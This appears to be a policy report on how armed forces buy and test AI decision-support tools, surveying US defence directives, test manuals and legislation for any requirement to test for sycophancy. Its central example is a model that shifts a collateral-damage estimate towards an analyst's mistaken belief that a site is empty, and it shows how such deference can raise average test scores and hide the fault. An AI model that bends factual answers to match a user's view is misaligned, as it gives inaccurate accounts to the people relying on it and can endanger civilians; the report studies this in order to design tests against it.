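# Defence procurement requirements for AI decision-support tools: testing, independent validation and checks for sycophancy

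## How armed forces buy and test AI decision-support tools

An AI decision-support system is software that uses artificial intelligence to analyse information or recommend actions to a person, who then makes the decision. Armed forces buy such systems to summarise intelligence, propose targets and rank courses of action. They do so through defence procurement, which runs from the first statement of a military need, through tenders and contracts, to the acceptance of a finished product. For software, the process continues after acceptance. During procurement, officials write requirements that set out what the product must do or what its supplier must prove.

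Procurement requirements may specify which tests a supplier must run, under what conditions, and whether anyone outside the supplier must repeat them. Language models, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have given buyers something new to test for, which researchers call sycophancy. The models' answers tend to shift towards the view a user has stated or implied, even when the evidence does not support the shift. In a tool that estimates how many civilians are near a target, sycophancy could get people killed. It is unclear whether any published procurement rule requires a test for it.

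### One request, from start to finish

In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a case in which intelligence analysts ask an AI system to find and rank targets in their area. The system combines intercepted messages between enemy commanders, satellite images of concealed vehicles, and social media posts in which nearby civilians mention unusual military movement. For each target, it lists a confidence level, the sources used and a collateral-damage estimate (the expected harm to civilians and civilian buildings).

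An analyst picks a target and asks for strike options. When new intelligence suggests that the target is about to move, the analyst asks for options that use only forces already in position. The revised plan uses a munition with a larger blast radius and comes with an updated estimate. The commander and a military lawyer must weigh the risk that the target escapes against the added risk to civilians.

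By the time a human authorises the strike, the software has already determined which sites the commander sees, in what order and with what numbers attached. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that such tools shape the range of choices before the human enters the process. That seems clearly right for the collateral-damage figure, which may be the only count of civilians the commander has unless somebody rechecks the imagery.

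The memo cites reports that Palantir's Maven Smart System, a targeting and intelligence platform used by the United States, incorporates Anthropic's language model Claude. The Dutch army is developing its own assistant, DefGPT, according to the Asser Institute, a research centre for international law in The Hague, in its notice on *Digital yes-men* (2025).

### Where a testing requirement can enter

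Procurement differs from country to country, but Goussac and Boulanin (2026), in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), identify six phases that most national systems share. Testing can be part of every phase. The right-hand column below applies each phase to the target list, with illustrative entries that don't come from any actual contract.

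| Phase | What testing could mean here | The target list |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment of operational requirements | Officials describe the real task, which fixes what a realistic test must resemble | Analysts need to sort hundreds of sightings within an hour |
| Specification of technical requirements | They set measurable limits and a way to measure them | A maximum error for collateral-damage estimates |
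| Exploration of suppliers and solicitation of tenders | They announce what evidence bidders must submit | Each bidder reports results on the same recorded cases |
| Evaluation, negotiation and selection | They check the bidders' evidence | Government staff run cases that no bidder has seen |
| Contract and delivery management | They make acceptance, and each later update, depend on a test | A new model version triggers a repeat of the trial |
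| Review | They monitor the product in service | Staff compare past estimates with damage on the ground |

Goussac and Boulanin describe the task of the second phase as writing requirements that are explicit, testable and contractable, and they warn that measures left out at this point may be difficult to retrofit. The contract then sets out what the supplier must deliver and prove, including claims about test results. If neither the requirements nor the contract mentions a given fault, the supplier is not obliged to test for it and the programme office is not obliged to ask about it, though either may still do so.

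Acceptance is the point at which the buyer agrees that the product is what it ordered. Traditional acceptance tests were developed for aircraft, missiles and vehicles, which respond to the same inputs in the same way each time, so engineers can take repeatable measurements of their behaviour. Machine-learning systems are harder to test this way. Formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a system behaves as specified, are difficult to apply to them, so testers rely instead on simulations and trials that cover only part of what the system might do. When an output is wrong, the cause is hard to find because the model is opaque.

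The six phases were designed with hardware in mind, and hardware can take many years to develop. Planners conceived the F-35 fighter in the mid-1990s, and the first aircraft arrived in 2011. For software, the phases often overlap and repeat. Representatives of Palantir and the arms company Anduril told a British parliamentary committee that AI firms measure product timelines in weeks or months. Some suppliers sell "AI as a service", which means they keep changing the product through a cloud platform after delivery. A requirement that applies only at delivery therefore covers much less of a language model's life than of a fighter's, and the model that passed the acceptance test may have left service before the first review.

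### What kind of test

Verification and validation are two of four terms that recur in procurement documents and that officials do not always distinguish. Verification checks a system against its specification. Validation checks whether the system serves its intended use in realistic conditions. NASA's *Software Assurance and Software Safety Standard* (2022) describes verification as ensuring that "you built it right" and validation as ensuring that "you built the right thing". NASA credits both definitions to IEEE 1012, the verification and validation standard of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. IEEE (2025) lists 1012-2024 as the current edition and extends its scope to commercial off-the-shelf products, so a military can apply the standard to a ready-made model as well as to custom software.

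A specification might require a collateral-damage estimate for every entry on the target list within ten seconds. Verification checks that the tool meets this requirement, which takes only a stopwatch and a log. Validation checks whether analysts on a night shift, with a target about to move, get estimates good enough to act on. A product can pass verification but fail validation. Sycophancy can easily go undetected in verification, because verification doesn't test for it unless the specification forbids it.

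NASA's *Independent Verification and Validation Technical Framework* (2023) has reviewers ask whether software will do what it is supposed to do, whether it will do anything it is not supposed to do, and whether it will respond as expected under adverse conditions. A check for sycophancy would fall under the second question, but someone still has to specify that the software is not supposed to agree with a mistaken analyst.

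Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still building the system, to find faults and check it against the specification. Operational testing has typical users work with the system in realistic conditions, to judge whether it is fit to field. For the target list, a developmental test might run recorded imagery with known answers through the software. An operational test would have a targeting team use it during an exercise, with incomplete intelligence and a commander who has already made up his mind.

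Sycophancy can appear only when a user, real or scripted, expresses an opinion, so a test that uses only recorded images cannot detect it. Operational testing might expose the fault by accident, but it might equally miss it, because the team asks each question once, in one wording, and never sees what the software would have returned to a colleague with the opposite hunch.

### Who does the testing

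Procurement texts can use the word "independent" loosely. NASA's 2022 standard defines independent verification and validation as the work of an organisation "technically, managerially, and financially independent" of the developer. NASA credits this definition to ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, a shared vocabulary for systems and software engineering, although the three-way division is commonly associated with IEEE 1012.

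The fullest explanation of the three kinds of separation is in the National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, which dates from the early 1990s and concerns the Space Shuttle. Technical independence requires testers who had no part in building the system and who form their own understanding of the problem. They also need their own tools, or must at least test any shared tool first, because a shared tool can hide an error. This applies to language models with little adjustment, since a question set written by the supplier, or a scoring program based on the supplier's own model, is a shared tool.

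Managerial independence means that the testers work for an organisation separate from both the contractor and the programme developing the system. They choose what to examine, which methods to use and when to test, and ideally they report to the developers and senior management at the same time. Financial independence means that neither the contractor nor the programme controls the testers' budget, so a programme in trouble cannot divert the money or use it to put pressure on them.

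An organisation can be independent in one way but not in another. The safety office at the Johnson Space Center reported directly to the centre's director, which made it managerially independent of the Shuttle programme. The National Academies judged that it was not financially independent, because part of its funding came from the Shuttle programme office.

The same text describes four arrangements in use at the time:

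- In the classical form all three separations hold. For the Trident submarine programme, one Navy laboratory wrote the software and another checked it.
- In the modified form a separate company does the checking, but it takes direction and money from the same organisation that manages the developers.
- In the internal form the developer's own staff do the checking and report to a different level of management.
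- In the embedded form the checkers work beside the developers and report to the same managers. The text concedes that this "can only barely be thought of as independent".

From here on, independent validation means validation by people who answer neither to the supplier nor to the office responsible for delivering the system. The classical arrangement meets this definition but the modified one does not, even though a contract could truthfully call the second company an independent assessor. This is the case to watch for in procurement documents.

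The US Air Force told the committee behind the text that the further checkers were from daily development, the longer their findings took to reach the people who could act on them. When software changes every few weeks, a slow, fully independent team may end up reporting on a version that no one uses any more. This is a reason to plan repeated independent checks, and perhaps to pair them with faster internal ones, although the internal checks would still not count as independent validation.

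NASA also offers an example of a firm rule. *Software Independent Verification and Validation*, a handbook page for an earlier edition of NASA's engineering requirements, obliges programme managers to ensure an independent check for certain projects, including human space flight and any project with a life-cycle cost above $1 billion. A dedicated NASA facility, funded and managed separately from the project, does the work. A project that wants an exemption must apply for a waiver, and the text specifies who can grant it.

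Governments need more than a supplier's assurances to verify its claims. Goussac and Boulanin conclude that states need to be able to test suppliers' claims about military AI independently, using either their own experts or trusted outside evaluators.

### Three ways to end up with the wrong number

An analyst working on a target list might believe that a site is empty when the evidence supports an estimate of eight civilians there.

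In the first version she includes her belief in the request and the software returns an estimate of two, but without it the software would have returned eight from the same evidence. *Digital Yes-Men* (Kwik, 2025), an article on military uses of AI, defines this sycophancy as a tendency of AI to align its outputs with a user's views or preferences even when the view is incorrect. A notice from the Asser Institute gives a similar example, in which a system reports that a military objective is clear of civilians when a family has just moved in to shelter from bombing. The notice attributes the tendency to training, because models learn from human language, which is often affirming, and the people who rate their answers give better marks to those that match their own beliefs.

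In the second version, the software returns eight for this site and zero for another, whatever the analyst types. She expected both to be empty, so she accepts the zero at once and sends the eight back for checking. Her expectations affect only how closely she checks the output. Psychologists call this confirmation bias, the tendency to accept information that fits what one already believes.

The third version does not depend on anyone's prior belief. The software returns zero because it used an out-of-date image, and the analyst passes the figure on because the system produced it and forty more entries remain. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

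Automation bias, confirmation bias and sycophancy can all give a commander the same false figure, but they need different tests. A tester can find automation bias by planting errors in the tool's outputs and counting how many the analysts catch, and confirmation bias by watching which outputs the analysts question. Both tests need human participants. Sycophancy is a property of the product, and a tester can look for it by keeping the evidence the same and changing the opinion in the request. Of the three, sycophancy is therefore the one a buyer can most directly ask a supplier to measure.

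Kwik theorises that the failures also reinforce one another. In the short term, he argues, sycophancy aggravates users' existing biases, and in the long term it leads whole organisations to trust their systems too much. His argument describes mechanisms without measuring them, but the short-term one is easy to follow. An analyst who has learned to distrust the tool will often compare its answer with her own judgement. A sycophantic answer passes that check because it repeats her judgement, and she mistakes it for a second opinion.

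Kwik also argues that designers can never remove sycophancy completely, so user training has to complement technical fixes. If he is right, requiring operator training is worthwhile, but it does not measure how sycophantic a particular product is.

### How a good score can hide the fault

The usual evidence of a tool's quality is its average accuracy on test questions. These questions are normally neutral, such as asking how many civilians are at a site without suggesting an answer, so the test cannot detect sycophancy. Adding opinions to the questions does not necessarily help, as simple algebra shows.

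Take a yes-or-no question, such as whether anyone lives in a building. Let *a* be the tool's accuracy when the operator offers no opinion. Let *p* be the share of cases in which an operator who does offer one is right, and *s* the chance that the tool abandons its own answer for the operator's when the two differ. Assume that the mistakes of tool and operator are unrelated. The tool gains when the operator is right and it would have been wrong, which happens in a share *p*(1 − *a*) of cases. It loses when the operator is wrong and it would have been right, a share (1 − *p*)*a*. Multiply both by *s*, subtract, and the accuracy with opinions included comes to:

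*a* + *s*(*p* − *a*)

A neutral test measures only *a*, so two products with the same *a* get the same score even if one always changes its answers to agree with the user and the other never does.

In an invented example, a tool is right 92% of the time on neutral questions and gives way to its operators in half of all disagreements. If the operators are right 95% of the time, the tool's average accuracy when they state their opinions rises to 93.5%, which is better than an otherwise identical tool that never gives way. Yet when the operator is wrong, which is when a second opinion is worth having, its accuracy falls from 92% to 46%. With operators who are right only 80% of the time, the average drops to 86%, a fall that a tester could notice.

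The assumption that analysts and software make unrelated mistakes is optimistic, since both often work from the same bad image. A collateral-damage estimate is also not a yes-or-no answer. Still, deferring to operators who are usually right tends to raise a tool's average accuracy, so a buyer who selects on that average can end up preferring the more sycophantic product. Buyers can detect this only if they see separate results for the cases in which the operator was wrong.

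### Five questions for every document

Five questions are enough to establish what a procurement document demands on these points.

1. Is it binding? Small words decide this. In NASA's standard "shall" marks a mandatory action, while "should" marks good practice that NASA recommends but does not require. Many military AI documents are strategies or statements of principle, which bind a supplier only if a contract repeats them.
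2. Does it cover decision support? Rules on weapons may not. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that Directive 3000.09, the main policy on autonomous weapons of the United States Department of Defense (DoD, also styled the Department of War since September 2025), leaves out systems that analyse intelligence or recommend targets. A similar doubt surrounds the treaty duty to review the legality of new "weapons, means and methods of warfare". The treaty does not define those terms, as Goussac and Boulanin point out, and some AI tools may fall outside them.
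3. Does it require testing? A duty to document, to consider risks or to provide assurance is something less.
4. By whom? The supplier, the programme office and an independent body are three different answers, and silence usually leaves the choice to the programme office.
5. Does it require a sycophancy test, meaning a test of whether the output moves towards the operator's view while the evidence stays fixed?

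A general commitment to reduce bias is not enough to answer yes to the last question. Such commitments appear in nearly every policy framework on military AI, but Goussac and Boulanin observe that the frameworks do not specify which kinds of bias they mean, and the stated concern is equitable outcomes. A supplier could meet such a commitment without checking whether its product tends to agree with whoever is using it.

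The fifth answer is based on a search for the terms "sycophancy", "confirmation bias", "automation bias", "expectation" and "independent". "Sycophancy" finds texts that name the fault. "Confirmation bias" and "automation bias" find texts on related human errors, which might cover sycophancy under those headings. "Expectation" is meant to find texts that avoid jargon and describe outputs that match what an operator expects. "Independent" is more relevant to the fourth question, but it leads quickly to the clauses on testing, where a requirement in unfamiliar words is most likely to appear.

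Every hit needs to be read in context. The SIPRI report, for example, uses "expectations" repeatedly, nearly always for what governments expect of suppliers, and mentions automation bias as something for training programmes to reduce. Neither use refers to a sycophancy test. The search can also miss relevant text. "Sycophancy" does not match "sycophantic", the form in Rosen and Anderson-Samways's memo, so the stem "sycophan" is the safer search string. A clause on "consistency across differently worded requests" might require much the same test without using any of the five terms, so the testing clauses need to be read in full even when the search finds nothing.

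When a search of a published procurement document finds no requirement to test for sycophancy, a company that prepares its bid from that text has no notice of such a duty, and an outsider cannot hold anyone to one. This report records the result as "not found in the public text".

It cannot establish that no such duty exists. Much defence contracting is classified or unpublished, and the details of a test programme tend to be in evaluation plans, annexes and contract deliverables that outsiders never see. Testers may also run a check that no document requires. Goussac and Boulanin drew on interviews with procurement officials and a closed workshop, and still found it difficult to establish how states carry their commitments on responsible AI into procurement. They recommend that governments publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates and testing protocols. Finding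 a clause that requires a test also does not show that anybody ran it.

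## What United States directives, test manuals and laws require

American requirements for testing AI decision-support systems are spread across a directive on weapons, a manual on operational testing, a guidebook on developmental testing and an act of Congress. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive and bring its other policies into line. A programme office buying a language model to help with target lists would have to read all of these documents, although the ones with the firmest testing duties mostly do not apply to such a model.

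How binding a text is depends partly on what kind of document it is. In webinar slides, CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre for cybersecurity and information systems, separates instructions and manuals, which set out what testing the department requires, from guidebooks, which explain how to do it. A directive sets policy and assigns responsibilities. All of these documents apply to the department's own offices, and to a supplier only through its contract.

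### Directive 3000.09

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* dates its most recent revision to January 2023. That version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), has the strictest testing language of any of these texts. It requires every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to undergo verification and validation of its hardware and software, and developmental and operational testing in realistic conditions, including against an adaptive enemy. These requirements apply whichever acquisition route the weapon takes and whether or not the Pentagon's central test offices oversee it.

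Testers must also analyse unanticipated emergent behaviour. For weapons that use AI, they must confirm that the AI is robust "according to design requirements" and that engineers can quickly reprogram it on new data. Later changes need further testing to ensure critical safety features still work.

These requirements apply to weapons. The directive excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems", which supports Rosen and Anderson-Samways' reading that it does not cover software for analysing intelligence or recommending targets. A program that runs on a headquarters server and produces a ranked list for a commander would most naturally be excluded.

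Target cueing, in which software points an operator to something that may be worth attacking, is an exception. The directive's glossary counts a weapon as semi-autonomous if it uses autonomy for tasks such as identifying potential targets, "cuing potential targets to operators" or prioritising selected targets, provided that the operator still decides what to engage. The same detection model therefore comes under the directive when an engineer builds it into a tank's sights, but probably does not when an analyst runs it at headquarters, even though the human judgement it informs could be much the same in both places. The directive takes its definition of "weapon system" from the department's dictionary of military terms, so it is arguable whether a targeting platform wired directly to launchers counts as one.

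*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that software which fuses sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right, and that this requires a new definition. If a new definition is needed, the present one leaves out at least some targeting software. But the proposal is aimed at software that chooses targets itself, so even the wider definition might not cover a tool that only ranks options for a commander.

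The directive requires three top officials to approve many autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons do not need this review, but they still need the testing, which the armed services carry out. An under secretary oversees and evaluates developmental testing. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who heads the Pentagon's operational test office, approves operational test plans for major programmes and for others under the office's oversight. The director reports to the Secretary of Defense and not to any programme, so an evaluation by that office would count as independent validation. For the remaining weapons, the directive leaves testing to the acquiring service, and the word "independent" does not occur in its provisions.

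The directive does not use any form of "sycophancy", "confirmation bias" or "automation bias". Its closest passage is a general principle that the department will minimise "unintended bias" in AI. Its rules on interfaces require them to give clear feedback on the system's status and to have controls that trained operators can readily understand, but do not cover whether the information on the screen is true.

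A tester could still base a check for sycophancy on the directive's requirement that designers minimise failures that lead to unintended engagements, since it lists "faulty human-machine interaction" among the causes of failure. If a cueing system labels a lorry as a missile launcher because the gunner has told it to expect one, and he fires, that plausibly counts as such a failure. But the directive also repeatedly uses the intentions of commanders and operators as the standard for judging weapons. That standard makes sense for the time and area within which a weapon may attack, but it works poorly for factual estimates. For example, a tool that simply agrees with a commander that a building is empty serves him badly if he intends to hit only empty buildings.

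### The update ordered in June 2026

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June 2026. It orders the Secretary of War to issue an updated Directive 3000.09 within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review the directive every year after that. It also rescinds the previous administration's memorandum on AI in national security and its attached guidance. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the new memorandum as reversing several oversight requirements from the Biden years.

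In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still treated the update as pending and urged the department to use it to tighten its definitions. No revised directive had appeared publicly by early December 2026, three months after the deadline, so the 2023 version was still the latest available to outsiders. The department may have issued a revision without publishing it, or missed the deadline.

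Several other orders in the memorandum could matter more for decision-support tools than the update does, because they apply to AI across the national security agencies and are not limited to weapons:

- By 3 September 2026, the Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget office were to issue a policy for governing AI in national security systems.
- By 3 October, the Secretary of War and the Director of National Intelligence were to submit standard methods for testing, evaluating, verifying and validating AI. White House officials then review the methods before publication, "where appropriate".
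- By the same date, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies were to change their procurement processes so that they can take on the most advanced models quickly and from several vendors.

The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can materially modify an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A buyer could use this approval step to insist on a new test when a supplier materially changes a model through the cloud, but the memorandum does not require a new test.

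The White House memorandum calls for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and defines each term. Robustness means maintaining a level of performance in a variety of circumstances, including some outside the intended ones. A language model whose accuracy drops sharply when the operator states a wrong opinion is hard to call robust in this sense. The standard methods could therefore include a sycophancy test without any change to the memorandum, although it does not mention one. The only bias it names is ideological bias, which is also the concern behind the "truth-seeking" clauses in some federal contracts.

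The memorandum binds the agencies it addresses, but it creates no right that outsiders can enforce. Some of the test methods may remain classified, since the memorandum requires the agencies to prepare them "at appropriate classification levels".

### Manual 5000.101 on operational testing

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) took effect on 9 December 2024 and sets binding procedures for operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled systems. Live-fire testing examines survivability and lethality. The manual's scope appears wide. It applies to AI-enabled systems on any acquisition pathway, and its glossary includes in that term any software, application or tool that operates even partly with AI, so a decision-support system can fall under the manual without being attached to a weapon.

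The manual excludes most of the AI relevant to this report, because its opening pages say it "does not apply to reinforcement learning, generative AI, and other advanced types of AI". Generative AI includes language models, and reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding the outcomes of its choices. The department promises to update the manual when test procedures for these techniques mature. For now, the department concentrates on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples.

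In the target-list tool described earlier, the manual would therefore cover a detector trained on labelled satellite images to find concealed vehicles, but not the language model that summarises the intercepts and answers the analyst's questions. Because the analyst talks to the language model, its answers are the most likely to shift towards her opinion. Elsewhere the manual has testers consider every model within a system and their combined outcomes, which might bring the language model back in, but it has no rule for products that mix covered and excluded AI. Although the manual does not apply to generative AI, it lists hallucinations among the things that a test plan must account for, and defines them as generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source.

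The provisions on test data are the most useful part for anyone drafting a sycophancy test. The manual distinguishes four sets:

- Training data teach the model. Testers may not use them to evaluate operational performance.
- Validation data come from the same population as the training data, and developers use them to tune the model. ("Validation" has its machine-learning sense here, which is unrelated to validating a system for its intended use.)
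- Test data measure the finished model. Developers and testers share them.
- Independent test data have no item in common with the other sets, and developers do not see them.

The independent data must represent real operations, include examples unlike those in training, and allow for "spurious or erroneous inputs". A mistaken hunch that an analyst types into a request is arguably an erroneous input. If the department extended the manual to language models with this wording unchanged, a tester could include such hunches in the hidden data and cite the manual as authority. The hidden data should also grow over time, which would make it harder for a supplier to train a model to pass.

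The manual's example methods include combinatorial testing, which systematically tries the possible interactions of a system's inputs. Treating the analyst's stated opinion as one of those inputs, and varying it while the imagery stays the same, comes close to a sycophancy test. The manual also lists differential testing, which compares the outputs of similar systems and treats disagreement as a sign of a fault. This method is less suitable for detecting sycophancy, because two language models that both defer to the analyst will agree with each other.

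The manual requires more than the directive does on human-machine teams. Test agencies must collect evidence on whether users can predict and interpret what the system does, and recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. The evidence must also cover "the existence of confidence between the user and the DoD system". Confidence is a strange thing to measure by itself, because users could have great confidence in a tool that is often wrong. A sycophantic tool would probably score well on confidence, and it would also be predictable, because an analyst can foresee that it will repeat what she just told it.

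The manual's exact wording matters, as it does in NASA's standard. For a covered system, tests of the AI model within the complete system "must include" its interaction with the human-machine team, so checking how analysts and software work together is compulsory. Tests of the model as a standalone component "may include" an evaluation of bias, safety and instability, so checking the model alone for bias is optional, even though sycophancy is easiest to measure there.

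The manual's independence requirements are stronger than those in most procurement texts. An operational test agency, which in each armed service sits outside the programme office, must plan and carry out the tests and keep the independent data away from the developers. The programme manager is still involved, working with the testers to set up a "trusted agent" that helps develop and maintain the test data. For systems on the Pentagon's oversight list, only the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation can approve exceptions to the manual.

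Testers also need access to the product. Under the manual, they work with the programme manager to "inform acquisition contracts" on obtaining the developer's training data, model architectures, trained parameters and training methods. Their duty is only to advise, so a contract can still omit this access. The buyer is in a good position to demand it for a model built to order, but the supplier of a commercial language model may refuse to hand over its trained parameters. Testers can then only put questions to the product and examine its answers, which is enough to test for sycophancy.

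The department's directives website carries the December 2024 edition, without the promised extension to generative AI.

### The 2025 guidebook on developmental testing

Two months after the manual, another Pentagon office published the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) for government test teams. The guidebook describes itself as consensus-based guidance. Test teams do not have to follow it unless a contract or a programme's test plan makes some part of it compulsory.

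The guidebook explains that AI is hard to test because its outputs are unpredictable, models can react strongly to small changes in input, and the software changes quickly. Test teams therefore struggle to generalise from a single test. Adding a sentence of opinion to a request is a small change in input, so a model that scores well on neutral requests may not score well on requests that include an opinion.

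The guidebook covers how to evaluate datasets, the models trained on them and the systems that contain the models. It lists human-machine teaming and "calibrated trust" among the areas in which early testing is critical to avoid costly rework. Trust is calibrated when people rely on a system about as much as its performance justifies. This is a better standard than the existence of confidence, which the manual uses, because it counts unearned confidence as a fault. An analyst who trusts a sycophantic tool more because it keeps agreeing with her has badly calibrated trust, even if she is content with the product.

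The guidebook is less useful on independence. It recommends that test teams join a project from the beginning, so that their measurements can shape the design and how the military plans to use the product. That makes sense for developmental testing, but by the National Academies' standard, a team that helped shape the design is no longer clearly independent. Its work would need a separate operational test before the result could count as independent validation.

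Like the manual, the guidebook postpones guidance on generative AI. It introduces language models in its overview of machine learning but leaves the "emerging issues" of testing generative AI to future releases. A separate guidebook on autonomous systems, which the Department of Defense (2026) dates to September 2025, does not replace this one.

The delay is defensible because nobody had settled on methods for the operational testing of language models in 2024, and a manual that prescribed bad tests could have given commanders false assurance. But the department did not delay adopting the models, and the memorandum of June 2026 orders it to adopt them faster.

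### Section 1533 of the defence authorisation act

Congress sets much of American defence policy through an annual law, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), which became law on 18 December 2025, requires the Pentagon to create a standard way of assessing AI models. Unlike the manual, the section does not exclude generative AI, and it is not limited to weapons.

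Subsection (a) creates a cross-functional team, drawn from several parts of the department, under the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer. The team must develop a "standardized assessment framework" for models already in use and guidelines for evaluating future ones. It must also set levels of assessment according to the risk of each use and establish processes for approving uses. The team's stated purpose includes enabling the rapid development or procurement of AI models, so the people who write the tests also have a duty to speed up adoption.

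The act lists what the framework has to contain:

- standards for the performance of models
- requirements for documenting how developers built them
- procedures for testing
- compliance with ethical principles
- methods of assessment, and time periods for validation
- security and compliance requirements
- procedures for reusing assessments by other government agencies
- anything else that the team considers appropriate

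Reusing other agencies' assessments could avoid much duplicated work, but it could also weaken validation. A civilian agency's test of a language model is unlikely to have involved a targeting team, so the framework would need to limit what such a test can replace. The "time periods for validating" models also matter. If the team that sets them chose two years, a supplier could replace the model many times between checks.

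The named members are the department's chief information officer, the under secretary for research and engineering, the acquisition executives of the armed services, and the AI and information chiefs of the services, the combatant commands and the Joint Staff. Congress guaranteed seats to the officials who buy and run AI systems but not to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office's main job is to judge whether new equipment works in operations. The team will still have testing expertise, because the under secretary's office oversees developmental testing, and the Secretary may add other members. The section makes the Secretary responsible for the assessments but does not specify who performs them or require independent validation.

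Subsection (b) requires the Secretary to designate organisations as functional leads for particular fields of use, based on their expertise and ability to set assessment standards. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer leads on business systems and gives department-wide guidance on commercial models. If an intelligence or targeting organisation led its own field, its standards could reflect how analysts actually work, but it would also be setting the standard for tools it depends on.

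Subsection (c) requires the Secretary to assess all "major" AI systems under the framework. A system must meet three conditions to count as major. It must be part of, or materially affect, an information system whose compromise would have serious consequences. It must support military operations, training or planning, or another of the department's functions. And it must have at least 500 users in the department each year.

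The 500-user threshold is a poor guide to danger. A specialised tool for collateral-damage estimates, used by 40 trained analysts in each of eight headquarters, would have 320 users and fall below the threshold, although every output may affect whether civilians live or die. A general assistant for staff work easily passes 500 users. Large targeting platforms will probably pass it too, and a small tool might come within the duty if the department treated it as part of such a platform, but the act does not define where one system ends and another begins. Systems used only for research or testing are exempt until the department deploys them.

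Subsection (d) sets four deadlines:

| Date | What must be complete |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | Creation of the team |
| 1 January 2027 | Designation of the functional leads |
| 1 June 2027 | The assessment framework and governance structure |
| 1 January 2028 | Assessment of all major AI systems |

By December 2026 only the first date had passed. It is uncertain whether the Pentagon formed the team on time. The act requires a briefing to the congressional defence committees within 30 days of each step but does not require a public announcement, so the team could be working without the public knowing. If the department keeps to the timetable, it will have seven months to apply a new framework to every major system. Subsection (e) ends the team on 31 December 2030 and requires the Secretary to name a successor before then.

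The section does not mention sycophancy or any of the related human biases. But the team writes the testing procedures, and the catch-all item allows it to add whatever it considers appropriate. Until June 2027, this is probably the easiest place in American defence policy to introduce a sycophancy test, because the team could add one without a new law or a revised manual.

### Speed, waivers and unpublished doctrine

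By contrast, the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 sets deadlines for fielding AI, including a goal of deploying the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. It also provides for a board that can waive non-statutory requirements, including those for testing.

The board can waive only "non-statutory" requirements. It could in principle set aside what the directive, the manual and the guidebook require, because these are the department's own texts. It cannot waive an act of Congress, so section 1533 and the provisions of federal law on which the manual rests are protected. But section 1533 leaves the content of the tests to the department. The board might therefore be able to excuse a product from a particular test that the framework prescribes, even though it could not abolish the assessment of major systems. How such a waiver would affect a commander's staff depends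 on whether anybody tells them about it.

Thirty days is also a short time for the department to complete testing, security approval and any contract changes. An automated sycophancy test could fit, because a script can run thousands of paired questions quickly. An exercise with a real targeting team would be much harder to arrange, so the deadline favours tests of the model alone, which the manual makes optional.

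Some of the rules that shape how staff use these tools are not public. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on joint targeting, the procedure by which American forces choose what to strike. The revision is unclassified, but the latest edition available to the public dates from 2018. Bloomberg reviewed the revision, and NDTV published its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The revision describes future systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them. It states a need for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI but does not supply them. In June the Pentagon announced that it would field AI tools for battle management, decision support and targeting. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That assurance addresses concerns about autonomous weapons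 but not sycophancy, in which a tool agrees too readily with the human in the loop.

### Pending legislation

The authorisation act for fiscal 2027 could create a new command for robotic and autonomous systems, with its own budget line and its own authority over operational testing. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* described the proposal in October 2026, citing section 917 of the Senate committee's version. The provision existed only in the Senate text, and it was unclear whether the final act would include it.

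Section 917 concerns drones and robots more than decision support, but it clearly raises the question of whether testing is independent. A command that pays for a system, uses it and judges whether it works would not provide independent validation in the sense used here, unless its testers answered to someone outside the part of the command that delivers the system. Having one command do all three would be faster, and the testers would know exactly how the troops intend to use the system.

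Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports on a Pentagon memo of 30 November that schedules talks with Congress by the end of December about the proposed powers of the Autonomous Warfare Command. If Congress passes no legislation, according to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate powers that he already has. This suggests that the necessary legislation had not been passed by the start of December. Neither section 917 nor a Senate bill of October 2026 on commercial frontier models binds anyone unless Congress enacts it.

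### Answers to the five questions

The table covers the texts already issued. "Not found" means not found in the public text.

| Text | Binding? | Covers decision support? | Requires testing? | By whom? | Sycophancy test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense, Directive 3000.09 | Yes, on the department | Only as part of a weapon, such as built-in target cueing | Yes, developmental and operational | The armed services; the central operational test office evaluates systems under its oversight | Not found |
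| White House, NSPM-11 | Yes, on the agencies | Yes | Yes, in general terms; standard methods were due in October 2026 | Not specified | Not found |
| Department of Defense, Manual 5000.101 | Yes, on the department | Yes, but not generative AI | Yes, operational, with data hidden from developers | Operational test agencies | Not found |
| Department of Defense, 2025 guidebook | No | Yes, with generative AI left to later releases | No, it advises on developmental testing | Government test teams | None required, as the text is guidance |
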